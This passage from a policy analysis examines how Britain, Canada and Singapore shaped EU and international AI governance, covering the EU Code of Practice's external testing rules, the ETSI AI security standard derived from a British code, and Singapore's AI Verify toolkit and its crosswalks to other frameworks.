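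Only three of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs were listed with a non-EU nationality: Bengio and Nitarshan Rajkumar, both Canadian, and Bommasani, an American. But at least seven of the 13 worked at universities in Canada, Britain or the United States, according to the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*. Foreign experience does not seem to have counted against them. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about the leaders' international expertise before the announcement.

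Several of them had close ties to the British government's work on AI:

- Rajkumar, a vice-chair for technical mitigation, had co-founded AISI while he was an adviser to the British technology secretary. Before that he was a researcher at Mila.
- Alexander Zacherl, a German vice-chair for risk assessment, had helped to build AISI's technical research team and its team for evaluating autonomous systems.
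- Markus Anderljung, a Swedish vice-chair for governance and a co-author of *From Turing to Tomorrow*, had been on secondment to the Cabinet Office.
- Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair for technical mitigation who runs a non-profit in Berlin, was the lead writer of the International Report.

With Bengio, that makes five of the nine people who wrote the safety and security chapter. Rajkumar and Zacherl have a fairly direct link to British public money, because they gained the relevant experience inside government. Privitera's link is weaker, because his institute is independent and Britain only commissioned the Report he worked on. None of the five represented Britain in drafting the Code.

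### External testing in successive drafts

Recital 114 of the AI Act allows companies to meet its testing requirements through "internal or independent external testing", so the Code's drafters had to decide when a company could rely on its own staff. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025), Soder and Oueslati, policy researchers who favoured strict rules, called mandatory external assessment arguably the most contentious measure of the drafting process.

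The first draft, from November 2024, called for external assessment but did not make clear who was qualified to do it. The chairs summarised the reactions in the second draft. Some participants wanted a stricter duty, others wanted a purely voluntary one, and all asked for more detail about the assessors. Companies objected that there were still few competent assessors, that testing might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could become a system of prior approval.

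The second draft gave the companies part of what they wanted. It limited the duty to certain cases, stressed that companies could disagree with an assessor's recommendations, and made the results due only when the model was released. The third draft, published in March 2025, tightened the duty again. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed that companies could less easily exempt themselves, but found the safeguards as a whole "considerably diluted from the first draft". The final version was stricter than the second draft on some points and less strict on others.

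| | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| When external assessment is due before release | If the company cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise or information to judge | By default, unless the model is at least as safe as a reference model or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator |
| What the outsiders do | Relevant parts of the whole risk assessment | Tests of the model |
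| If the company finds nobody | It relies on its own assessment and explains why | It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable |
| Who qualifies | The AI Office, or others, including government bodies, that it recognises or that meet set criteria | Independent evaluators that meet criteria for expertise and security |
| Wait before testers can publish findings on a released model | 60 days, as a possible indicator of compliance | Up to 30 business days, except in special cases |

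The final Code thus made external testing the default, which the Act had not done, but it narrowed outside evaluators' task from parts of the risk assessment to tests of the model. A company still estimates how likely each risk is to cause harm itself, and it decides which risks to examine beyond the four that the Code specifies. It also keeps more ways to avoid external testing than the word "default" suggests, because a developer that releases a series of similar models can often seek an exemption by comparing the new model with its predecessor. To qualify, the developer must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk.

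In March 2025 Soder and Oueslati proposed external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code uses the same structure and gives a public call open for 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of a sufficient search. The proposal could plausibly have influenced this change, but the third draft had already moved in that direction, and hundreds of participants were commenting at the same time.

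AISI's experience plausibly influenced the Code too, though its effect is just as hard to isolate. Under the final Code, evaluators should have adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out) and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Somebody who had negotiated with companies for AISI would know why each of these terms matters, and two of the drafters had experience of setting up the institute. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the third draft drew largely on the companies' existing practices and international commitments. Since those practices already included testing by AISI, both explanations may be true. British experience probably improved the details of the provision, and only possibly made external testing the default.

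It is even harder to trace what companies or governments removed. The second draft had numerical indicators of compliance, such as access for outside testers within 30 days of a request. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the third draft dropped all of them. The explanations in the second draft attribute changes to groups of respondents, never to a named company or government, so readers can't tell from them whether a particular developer or member state got the changes it wanted.

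For a state outside the EU, the most valuable detail may be that the Code's final criteria for assessors do not mention where they reside. The second draft explicitly did not require them to reside in the EU and left room for foreign government bodies' results to count. AISI or the Canadian institute could therefore probably carry out tests that help a company comply with EU law. The company would still have to choose them, and the duty to test before release applies only to models that the developer intends to put on the EU market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

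### Canadian money and the lapsed Canadian bill

Canada had invested in Bengio's field long before anyone planned an EU code. In 2017 it became one of the first countries with a national AI strategy. The federal government gave the research organisation CIFAR C$125 million over five years, mainly to attract and keep researchers at three institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The 2021 budget added as much as C$443.8 million over ten years. The strategy focused mainly on talent and economic growth, although one of its original goals was to make Canada a leading voice on the ethical, legal and policy questions AI raises.

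In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The act would have imposed duties on the companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems and left much of the detail to later regulations. A parliamentary committee was still examining the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and Parliament was suspended, which caused the bill to lapse. Six months later the EU published its Code of Practice, with a safety and security chapter written by nine people, two of them Canadian.

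In April 2024 Canada announced C$2.4 billion for AI, most of it for computing. The package funded the two efforts separately, with C$50 million for a safety institute and C$5.1 million for an office to enforce the planned Act. The institute opened in November 2024, but by January 2025 the office had no Act to enforce. The institute's funding averages C$10 million a year over five years, less than a tenth of AISI's budget.

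The Canadian institute cannot have been the source of Canada's influence on the Report or the Code, because it opened after Bengio became chair of the Report in 2023 and after the EU appointed him and Rajkumar in September 2024. The 2017 strategy explains only part of Bengio's standing. He had taught in Montréal since 1993, CIFAR had supported his research since 2004, and most of the work that won him the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, came before the strategy. The newer money did help pay for Mila, which employed Rajkumar for a time and now provides part of the Report's secretariat.

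This fits Bach and Newman's argument that states rely on capacity they built earlier, usually for other purposes. It also suggests that a government would struggle to repeat the result deliberately. Canada supported neural networks when few others did, and nobody could have known that one of the researchers would draft European rules two decades later.

### Does an independent expert count as national influence?

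The argument for counting this as regulatory influence is that a state influences a rule if its action changes the rule, even if the state neither intended the change nor controlled the person who made it. If Canadian grants kept Bengio in the field and in Canada, and he changed the Code, then Canadian spending influenced the Code.

Both conditions are uncertain. Bengio could have worked almost anywhere, and an American university would probably have paid him more, but he might have written the same text there. Few people understand frontier risks, but the AI Office could still have found another chair with similar views. The drafters also moved between countries so often that it is hard to credit any one country. Rajkumar had worked at a Canadian institute and advised a British minister, and he was a doctoral student in Cambridge when he became a vice-chair. Canada and Britain could both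 claim credit for his work, and adding up such claims would count the same influence twice.

Another objection is that a government that funds these scientists may see them write rules abroad that it would have rejected at home, and its companies would have to follow those rules when they sell into Europe. The EU chose the chairs partly for their independence, so an expert who took instructions from Ottawa or London would have been unsuitable. The chairs brought their own views to Brussels. Bengio had urged Canadian legislators to pass the lapsed bill, and his role in Brussels did not revive it.

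Canada's spending therefore supported influential researchers, but their influence hardly counts as the Canadian government's. Britain has a somewhat stronger claim to influence through the Report, because its government chose the subject and the chair and still runs the secretariat. But the Report changed little in the rules examined here, and the more consequential Code came from people Britain no longer employed. Both governments had the least control over the work where their funding probably mattered most.

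The EU has since limited the share of outsiders on its scientific panel, which advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can alert it to systemic risks. The panel has up to 60 members, and under the Commission's 2025 rules at most a fifth of them, or 12 people, may come from "third countries", which include Britain and Canada. Three of the Code's 13 leaders were outsiders by nationality, only slightly more than a fifth.

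Foreign institutes have another route that does not depend on nationality. When signatories of the Code identify risks, they must consider relevant information from the scientific panel and from other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. Samwald and colleagues give the example of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which includes the British and Canadian institutes. If the AI Office endorsed the network, a finding that the network sent to a developer could become part of a risk assessment under EU law.

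## A British security code that became a European standard

The British government itself supplied the text of a European technical standard on AI security. It commissioned research, wrote a voluntary code, and took the code to ETSI, one of the three official European standards bodies, which adopted it nearly word for word as European Standard EN 304 223 in December 2025. By contrast, the scientists who drafted the EU's Code of Practice represented only themselves, even where Britain or Canada had paid for their earlier work.

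The standard covers protecting AI systems from attackers, who may poison the training data, steal a model or manipulate it with hidden instructions. It does not deal with dangerous capabilities or loss of human control, the main subjects of AISI's work. DSIT made this distinction in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, although it also called security a precondition for safety. The case is therefore good evidence of what a state outside the EU can do in a standards body, but only indirect evidence about safety research.

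### Four studies and a consultation

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, and its American counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. That month DSIT also began paying for research. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement register, lists an £82,000 contract with the accountancy firm Grant Thornton to assess the cyber risks to AI by the end of February 2024. The consultants reviewed the literature and interviewed clients for the UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence*. The report describes vulnerabilities at every stage of an AI system's life and 22 examples of attacks, most of them demonstrations by researchers.

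The code drew on three other studies. Queen's University Belfast mapped the existing research and analysed 415 sources in full. The security company Mindgard extracted 45 different recommendations from 67 publications. IFF Research surveyed 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, and 47% had no security practices specific to AI.

The four studies mostly collected and sorted what others had found or recommended, and none developed a new way to secure a model. The code that followed cites guidance from Google, Amazon, OpenAI and the American, German and Australian governments. Drawing on existing guidance probably made the code easier to accept, since a standards committee has little reason to reject advice that many of its members already give.

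DSIT published the studies and a draft code with 12 principles on 15 May 2024 and invited comments until 9 August. In the draft, DSIT already named ETSI as the next step. It had also hired help to draft the ETSI standard, under a contract that started on 9 May, six days before the consultation opened (Contracts Finder, 2024). DSIT could still have changed course, but it had clearly made a plan before the replies came in.

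DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question on DSIT's plan, 80% agreed with a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Some opponents saw no need for another standard, while others wanted compulsory requirements immediately. DSIT then added a thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models, removed fixed deadlines such as a six-monthly review of training materials, and dropped the term "data controller" because it has a specific meaning in data protection law. It published the final version, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January.

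### What survived at ETSI

ETSI completed its version, technical specification TS 104 223, 74 days later, on 15 April 2025. An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification by itself, but a European Standard also needs the approval of national standards organisations. These organisations considered the text from 8 September to 8 December, and ETSI adopted it on the last day as version 2.1.1 of *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. The Estonian and Slovenian bodies, EVS and SIST, list national versions.

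All 72 numbered provisions of the British code reappear in the European Standard, in the same order and with the same force. In both texts, 49 provisions contain the word "shall", which marks a requirement in standards, and the other 23 are only recommendations. Three examples show where the two texts differ.

| Subject | British draft, May 2024 | British code, January 2025 | European Standard, December 2025 |
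|---|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers | System operators must assess the security of an outside model provider | Developers and operators must assess any outside provider and should ensure that it follows the code | The same, with "the present document" instead of the code |
| Security testing | Developers must test before release; evaluations should include simulated attacks and, where possible, independent outsiders | Developers must test before release and operators before deployment; both should use skilled, independent security testers | The same |
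| Disposal | No principle | Those who transfer or retire a model must involve the data's custodians and dispose of the assets securely | The same, with a grammatical slip corrected |

The consultation changed all three provisions, but ETSI changed hardly anything. It added notes on how the standard's "developers" and "operators" correspond to roles in the AI Act, and it replaced "UK consumers" with "consumers". It also turned one British recommendation to consider testing before deployment into a note, which explains the text but creates no requirements. Independent testing remained a recommendation throughout, which is weaker than the EU Code of Practice's default of external testing.

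The European Standard still contains some text left over from its British origin. Its definition of end-users refers to expectations that "the voluntary Code" has placed on developers. Two of its cross-references, on securing data and on open-source models, have counterparts in the British draft of May 2024 but not in the published code. The ETSI drafters therefore probably worked from an earlier British version, which would help to explain how they finished within 74 days.

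British influence on the content and timing of this standard is well supported. Adoption was close to complete by the measure that DellaVigna and colleagues applied to city letters, and the drafting contract documents how Britain influenced the text. Without Britain, ETSI might well have written security requirements for AI eventually, because it already had a committee on the subject and plenty of published guidance. But those requirements would probably not have been ready by 2025, and they would hardly have contained the same 72 provisions in the same order.

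It is less clear that this voluntary standard has changed what companies do. Its provision on outside suppliers could help it spread, because a company that follows it should also ensure that its suppliers do. A large buyer could use contracts to require many smaller firms to follow the standard, but the buyer would have to adopt it first.

### Who can join and who can vote

ETSI began as a telecommunications body. Companies, universities and government departments join it directly, and full membership is open to organisations from a European telecommunications area much larger than the EU, so British members kept their place after Brexit. Committees try to reach consensus. If they have to vote, a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast. Larger members have more votes, based on turnover for companies and the size of the economy for governments.

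DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. Direct membership also lets a government send its own expert with its own draft, without first persuading a national committee to adopt it as the country's position. National bodies vote only when a specification is to become a European Standard, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) then votes for Britain.

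CEN and CENELEC, the other two official bodies, have one national member per country. An engineer who wants to influence a text usually joins a committee of the national body, which sends delegates to the European committee and votes on the result. Votes from more populous countries count for more. BSI is still a full member of both, as are the national bodies of several other countries outside the EU. Like every member, it has to adopt their European standards and withdraw conflicting national ones. This system makes it harder for one well-prepared government to get its text through, but the resulting standards have support from more countries.

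Britain thus still has a say in all three bodies, though it has no vote on EU law. How much that say matters depends on whether EU law gives a standard any legal effect.

### From European Standard to harmonised standard

"European Standard" sounds like part of EU law, but most such standards have no special legal status. To create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, a standard has to go through these steps:

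1. The European Commission formally requests a standard for particular requirements in the Act.
2. The standards body accepts the request, and a committee drafts a text that covers those requirements.
3. National bodies comment on the draft and vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses whether the adopted standard does what it requested.
5. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

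Authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, but only after the last step. They can still rebut the presumption with evidence. The company may comply in another way, but then it must show that its method is good enough.

EN 304 223 does not appear to have this status. In May 2023 the Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI. EN 304 223 mentions no Commission request and lists the AI Act only among its informative references, which users don't need in order to comply. It also lacks the annex that normally matches the clauses of a harmonised standard to the articles of a law. EVS also enters "None" under directives or regulations in the Estonian catalogue, though a catalogue entry proves little by itself.

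The Commission could in principle ask for a version of the standard that supports the AI Act. The standard already covers attacks such as data poisoning, which the Act requires high-risk systems to resist. But the text would need changes. For example, one provision lets operators choose their security controls according to cost and "corporate risk tolerance". The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company's willingness to take risks is a poor guide to how much risk those people should have to accept.

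CEN and CENELEC are writing their own AI standards, including one on cyber security, in a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but no draft reached public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments, until the one on quality management did in October 2025. A month later the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties, largely because companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards existed. The EU adopted a delay in 2026, which gives JTC 21 more time to write the standards and outsiders such as BSI more time to influence drafts that have not yet reached a final vote.

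The EU has also reduced outsiders' power over these standards. Under a regulation that has applied since July 2023, only national standards bodies may take the main decisions on a standard that the Commission has requested, including whether to adopt it. The change affected ETSI most, because companies had been voting there directly. EU law defines a national standards body as one that a member state has notified to the Commission, which excludes BSI. British experts can still help write such a standard, but Britain cannot count on a vote in the main decisions.

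Britain therefore had the most freedom at ETSI where the legal stakes were lowest. A technical specification needed only a committee's approval, a European Standard needed a vote by national standards bodies, including BSI, and a harmonised standard would need decisions that the EU has reserved for its own side. Britain had a good text and had paid for the right expertise, but it could not obtain a harmonised standard without the Commission.

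### What the money bought

Standards bodies rarely pay the people who write standards. Employers, clients or governments pay for their time, so whoever can afford a capable editor for a year has an advantage over members who only send comments. The British contracts show how much such an editor costs.

| Work | Period or date | Listed value |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of cyber risks to AI | November 2023 to February 2024 | £82,000 |
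| Drafting and promoting the ETSI standard on AI security | May 2024 to May 2025 | £79,800 to £120,000 |
| Updating the ETSI standard for connected consumer devices | until May 2025 | £45,000 |
| Further work on AI security standards | published July 2026 | £84,500 |

The first two contracts, which led directly to the standard, were worth between £161,800 and £202,000. The higher figure is about 0.3% of what AISI receives in a year. Both figures leave out the cost of the other three studies, the implementation guide, and the time of officials at DSIT and the NCSC. The government published the research under a £2.6 billion cyber strategy. The research also drew on expertise that the NCSC had built up for other purposes, so a country without such an agency could not buy the same result for £200,000.

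The drafting contract went to Accenture, according to DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)*. Intelapp's *Cyber Security of AI Standards Consultancy Support* lists the supplier's duties as drafting technical text, attending the committee's meetings and winning stakeholders' support for the standard. The supplier also had to be an active member of standards bodies already, and a credible technical expert within them. Britain was therefore paying for the supplier's reputation as well as its time. A newcomer with the same technical knowledge would have needed months to learn who could block a proposal and how to word it to avoid their objections.

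The contract for connected devices continues earlier work that used the same method. Intelapp's *Internet of Things Standards Consultancy Support* gives the £45,000 figure, which may be the top of a range. Britain published a security code for these devices in 2018, and ETSI based its standard EN 303 645 on it. Parliament later made some of the code's requirements compulsory in Britain. DSIT therefore had a tested procedure and contacts in ETSI before it turned to AI.

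By 2026 the government was stating the aim openly. One purpose of the latest contract was to "Embed UK policy priorities and DSIT Codes of Practice into global standards", according to the text reproduced by the procurement site Stotles. BidSonar's *Developing AI Cybersecurity Standards for the UK* (2026) lists what appears to be the same contract, at £84,500. DSIT also supports the AI Standards Hub, which is jointly run by the Alan Turing Institute, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. In August 2025 the government awarded a contract for the Hub. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the aim was to increase Britain's influence on AI standards.

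A first draft is probably the most valuable thing this money can buy. Once a committee has a complete text, members who dislike a provision have to propose a better one and persuade the others, and members with no opinion will let it stand. DSIT also brought a practical guide it had commissioned from John Sotiropoulos of the software company Kainos. The guide was to become an ETSI report, TR 104 128, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). Users of the standard would then also turn to British advice on how to apply it.

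Test data is another possible contribution, though little in EN 304 223 depends on it. The standard requires developers to test their models for security before release but gives no test procedure, success rate or threshold. ETSI covers assessment in a separate specification, TS 104 216, where results from a body such as AISI could matter more. A committee deciding how many attempts an attacker should get, or which result counts as a failure, needs data on how real models behave, which it could not have taken from earlier guidance.

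In return, Britain promised to rewrite its own code to match whatever ETSI produced, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that the update would follow soon. The promise could have been a serious concession if the committee had rewritten the text, but it was a small one because Britain had mostly written the standard itself.

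### Industry's weight and the choice of forum

Governments are seldom the largest group in these committees. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the JTC 21 members it identified came from companies or consultancies. This matters because the people who write a test may work for the companies that will have to pass it. But the figure does not measure members' influence on the text, and employers can be a misleading guide to interests. A similar count at ETSI, for example, would probably classify an Accenture consultant who was drafting for the British government as industry.

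Industry also has a legitimate reason to take part, because its engineers know which controls work and what they cost. The danger of its involvement is greatest where a standard decides how much protection the public gets. Companies and their customers both benefit from securing a model against theft, so ETSI's subject was relatively easy. A committee that had to set a limit on dangerous capabilities, or say when a developer must not release a model, would face a sharper conflict between the companies and the public, and might change a British first draft more than ETSI did.

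A small government can also choose a forum with fewer members, though it then gives up some legitimacy. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024), Kristina Fort considers three formats for the institutes' work on standards: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in May 2024, those countries plus China, and a forum open to the whole world. A small group with similar expertise can agree faster and discuss sensitive tests more freely. A broader group's standard has more legitimacy with countries that would otherwise have had no part in writing it, and including China covers developers whom the first group would leave out.

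Fort recommends using the formats in parallel, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. The British code followed a similar approach on a smaller scale, but used the formats one after the other. A small team wrote the draft, a specialist committee turned it into a specification within months, and national bodies gave it wider standing as a European Standard by the end of the year. This order suited Britain because the broader group received a finished text and changed almost none of it. A country that joined only at the last stage would find the order less attractive, because it could vote against the standard but would have little chance of writing a different one.

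## Singapore: testing tools, comparison tables and joint exercises

Singapore has no frontier AI developer, no national vote on European standards, and a home market too small to make foreign companies change their products. It has tried to influence AI governance by making it easier for companies to satisfy several countries' regimes at once. Companies that sell in several countries face multiple sets of guidance with similar content in different words. Singapore offers them a test they can run once, and tables that match the test's parts to foreign frameworks. Other governments don't have to change anything to accept this, so it meets little resistance, but it is also hard to tell whether it has influenced any of their rules.

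### A research centre with a second job

In 2024 the Singaporean government gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, which it had launched at Nanyang Technological University in 2022. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us* page, the Centre leads the technical work, while the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, sets policy and represents the institute abroad.

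IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the Centre through a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022. The money comes from the national research plan, which runs to 2025, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies*. The grant predates the institute and also covers privacy, digital identity and the training of 100 researchers. The government has not published a separate figure for the institute. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison, puts the grant at US$37 million and notes that outsiders did not know how much was left. The full grant, which is meant to last several years, is less than half of AISI's annual funding.

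With so little money, the institute has specialised. It tests how well models work in languages other than English and how safely AI agents behave when they carry out tasks on their own. It has worked with the Japanese institute to translate safety benchmarks, with the Canadian one to check whether AI models used as judges score consistently across languages, and with the Korean one to study whether agents leak data during routine work. Researchers can do most of this on models that are already public, so the American review of new models hardly affects it. Multilingual testing also suits Singapore, which has four official languages and neighbours with many more.

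### What an AI Verify report certifies

Singapore's best-known tool, AI Verify, is older than the country's institute. IMDA and the privacy regulator launched an early version of this framework and software toolkit for testing AI systems in May 2022, and released it as open source in June 2023. An update in May 2025 extended the framework to generative AI. The framework covers 11 principles, including transparency, fairness, security and human oversight. The AI Verify Foundation maintains it, and the foundation's web page *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks.

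A company can run AI Verify on its own premises, without sending its model or data to the government. In the technical tests, which are one of the assessment's two parts, the software runs the model on a test dataset. It measures which inputs influence the predictions, how much accuracy falls when somebody alters the data, and whether errors are more common for some groups than others. These tests were designed for models that predict a category or a number, such as a credit score. For large language models, Singapore has a separate open-source tool called Moonshot.

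The process checks are a long questionnaire. Each item specifies an outcome, a step towards it and the evidence the company should hold. One item in the 2025 *AI Verify Testing Framework* concerns consistency. The company should run the model several times on the same input, check that the outputs stay within limits set by the system's owner, and document the result. It then answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. The software combines the answers and test results into a report that the company can show to customers, auditors or regulators.

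The AI Verify Foundation's sample *Summary Report Binary Classification Model for Credit Risk* (2023) shows that an AI Verify report with poor results is as valid as one with perfect results. In the sample, a fictional company has tested a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The model's accuracy falls from 50% on the original data to 26% on altered data, and the inputs that influence its predictions include race and gender. Of 85 process checks, the company has answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The report comments on the weaknesses and suggests remedies.

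The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that AI Verify sets no pass mark. Only an unmodified report from the toolkit may carry the AI Verify name, so a reader can expect the results to come from the standard tests. But the report doesn't show that the model is safe, or that anyone outside the company has looked at the evidence behind a "yes" answer. The company also chooses the test data and the measure of fairness. An independent tester can use the same toolkit, which would make the answers more credible, but companies don't have to hire one.

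This still has some value, because a bank that buys the model can see that it is fragile and ask why the company answered "no" 29 times. But readers will find this information only if they read past the report's cover.

### One check in three frameworks

AI Verify's international role depends mainly on its "crosswalks", tables that match its checks to the parts of another framework. The first, published in October 2023, covers the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI. That framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Another covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Independent auditors can certify that companies meet this standard.

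AI Verify check 3.13, as it was then numbered, applies to a company that uses another party's model or one whose workings it can't inspect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* (2024) reproduces the wording, which says the company should "assess the vendor's claim on accuracy". The table shows where the check appears in the crosswalks by NIST (2023) and in AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024).

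| Framework | Where check 3.13 fits | What that part covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Reproducibility | Getting consistent and traceable results |
| NIST's framework | GOVERN 6, MAP 4 and MANAGE 3 | Risks from other companies' software, data and services |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Section A.6, with the other checks from 3.6 to 3.14 | The system's life cycle, including verification, deployment and monitoring |

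Suppose a bank buys a credit model whose vendor claims 90% accuracy. The bank runs the model on several thousand of its own past loans, finds that it is right 84% of the time, and records the result together with its decision on whether to use the model. The bank can use that record for three frameworks: to answer "yes" to check 3.13, to provide evidence that it manages risks from suppliers as GOVERN 6 requires, and to show an ISO auditor who asks how it validates its systems. (The figures are invented, and the example assumes that 3.13 meant the same check in both tables.)

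The bank still has much to do. For GOVERN 6 alone, the crosswalk also lists checks on privacy notices, plans for system failures, the origin of data and the model's suitability for the task. An ISO auditor would want to examine the bank's whole management system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* points out that the matches are not one-to-one. The crosswalk also leaves out AI Verify's technical tests, because the American framework has no toolkit to compare them with. The think tank argues that the tests can still help a company achieve what the framework recommends, for example by measuring fairness across groups.

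A newer crosswalk by NIST (2025) covers generative AI in much more detail, but some of its matches seem loose. It lists more than 200 actions that NIST suggests and matches each with at least one AI Verify check. One accountability check appears next to 19 of these actions, and a single piece of evidence could hardly satisfy all of them. Companies would do better to use the table to find related requirements than as proof that they have met them.

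### Who uses it abroad

The crosswalks are good evidence that NIST took Singapore's work seriously, but weak evidence that this work changed American guidance. According to insiders cited by the Future of Privacy Forum, NIST and IMDA started working together while NIST was still developing its framework, so Singaporean ideas could have reached the drafters in time. The crosswalk to that framework cannot confirm this, because it came out nine months after the framework and only compares the finished texts. In 2025, NIST probably influenced Singapore instead. NIST's guidance on generative AI dated from 2024, and Singapore released its own update for generative AI in 2025, in the same month as the crosswalk to that guidance.

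NIST lists both crosswalks on its *Crosswalk Documents* page, alongside tables for other frameworks, some from outside providers. The listing helps American companies find AI Verify, but it doesn't mean NIST would accept an AI Verify report as proof of compliance. NIST's framework is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty for such a report to satisfy.

IMDA consulted foreign companies when developing AI Verify, including Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Standard Chartered, according to the Foundation. Their advice probably made the tool more practical, but the companies may not have used it on their own products. Several also sell AI systems that customers might want to test, so they had reason to prefer a tool without a pass mark.

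The clearest foreign use of Singapore's work involves two newer products, Moonshot and IMDA's "starter kit". In July 2026 an international network of AI institutes published guidance on testing language models. It refers evaluators to the starter kit for advice on matching tests to business objectives, and it mentions Moonshot alongside the British Inspect as software that comes with many public benchmarks. Government institutes wrote the guidance for testers in other countries, so these references count as uptake if "rule" is defined loosely. But nobody has to follow the guidance, and Singapore belongs to the network, so its own staff could have proposed the references.

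### Chinese and American researchers on one list

Singapore has good relations with both China and the United States, an advantage that money can't easily buy. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries for the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Bengio was one of the organisers. In May the participants published the "Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities", which builds on the International AI Safety Report that he chairs.

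The Singapore Consensus sorts research problems into three groups. Work on risk assessment would find out what a system can do and how much harm it could cause. Work on development would help companies build systems that reliably do what their designers specify. Work on control covers what happens after deployment, including how to monitor a system and intervene when it misbehaves. It also argues that rivals share an interest in some of this research, because an accident or a system that nobody can control would harm them all.

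The document committed nobody to spend money or change a rule, and agreeing on a list of research problems is much easier than agreeing on who must solve them. Singapore AISI presents the meeting as a contribution to global priorities but does not name a research budget or regulation that followed from it. AISI's Alignment Project funds work on some of the same problems, but researchers had been asking for such work for years, so the overlap is weak evidence of Singapore's influence. An effect on funding or rules is possible. The meeting may also have made later contact between Chinese and American scientists easier, which is valuable but would be hard to detect in budgets or laws.

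### From "safety institutes" to "measurement"

Singapore belongs to a more formal group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which does not include China. Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to cooperate through their AI safety institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November, under American leadership. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

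Most members of the network have no leading AI company and depend on others for information about new models. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information the British and American institutes could give them by the risk of a leak. She recommends sharing evaluation standards, testing software and lessons on running an institute by default. She advises against sharing pre-release test results or access to unreleased models with the network, because a leak could damage the companies' trust or help an adversary. If the two institutes follow this advice, a member like Singapore will get methods from the network but must arrange its own access to unreleased models.

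The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names. The network's new name fits what its members can most easily agree on, since they have very different laws and politics but all need reliable tests.

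In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, promised that best practice on evaluating models would appear at the network's July meeting, as Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported. The network kept to this date and completed its first guidance document around its meeting in Seoul that month. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It takes them through these steps:

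1. Decide why the evaluation is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose a benchmark that measures this, is neither too easy nor too hard, and is unlikely to have been in the model's training data.
3. Fix the procedure, including the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring rules.
4. Find out how to get the model's best performance, since a badly worded prompt can hide an ability that the model has.
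5. Run the test, keep records and look for errors in the set-up.

The advice on comparisons is the most useful for combining results from several countries. Evaluators should always score different models the same way, but they may vary the prompts when testing the most each model can do. They should also check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgements.

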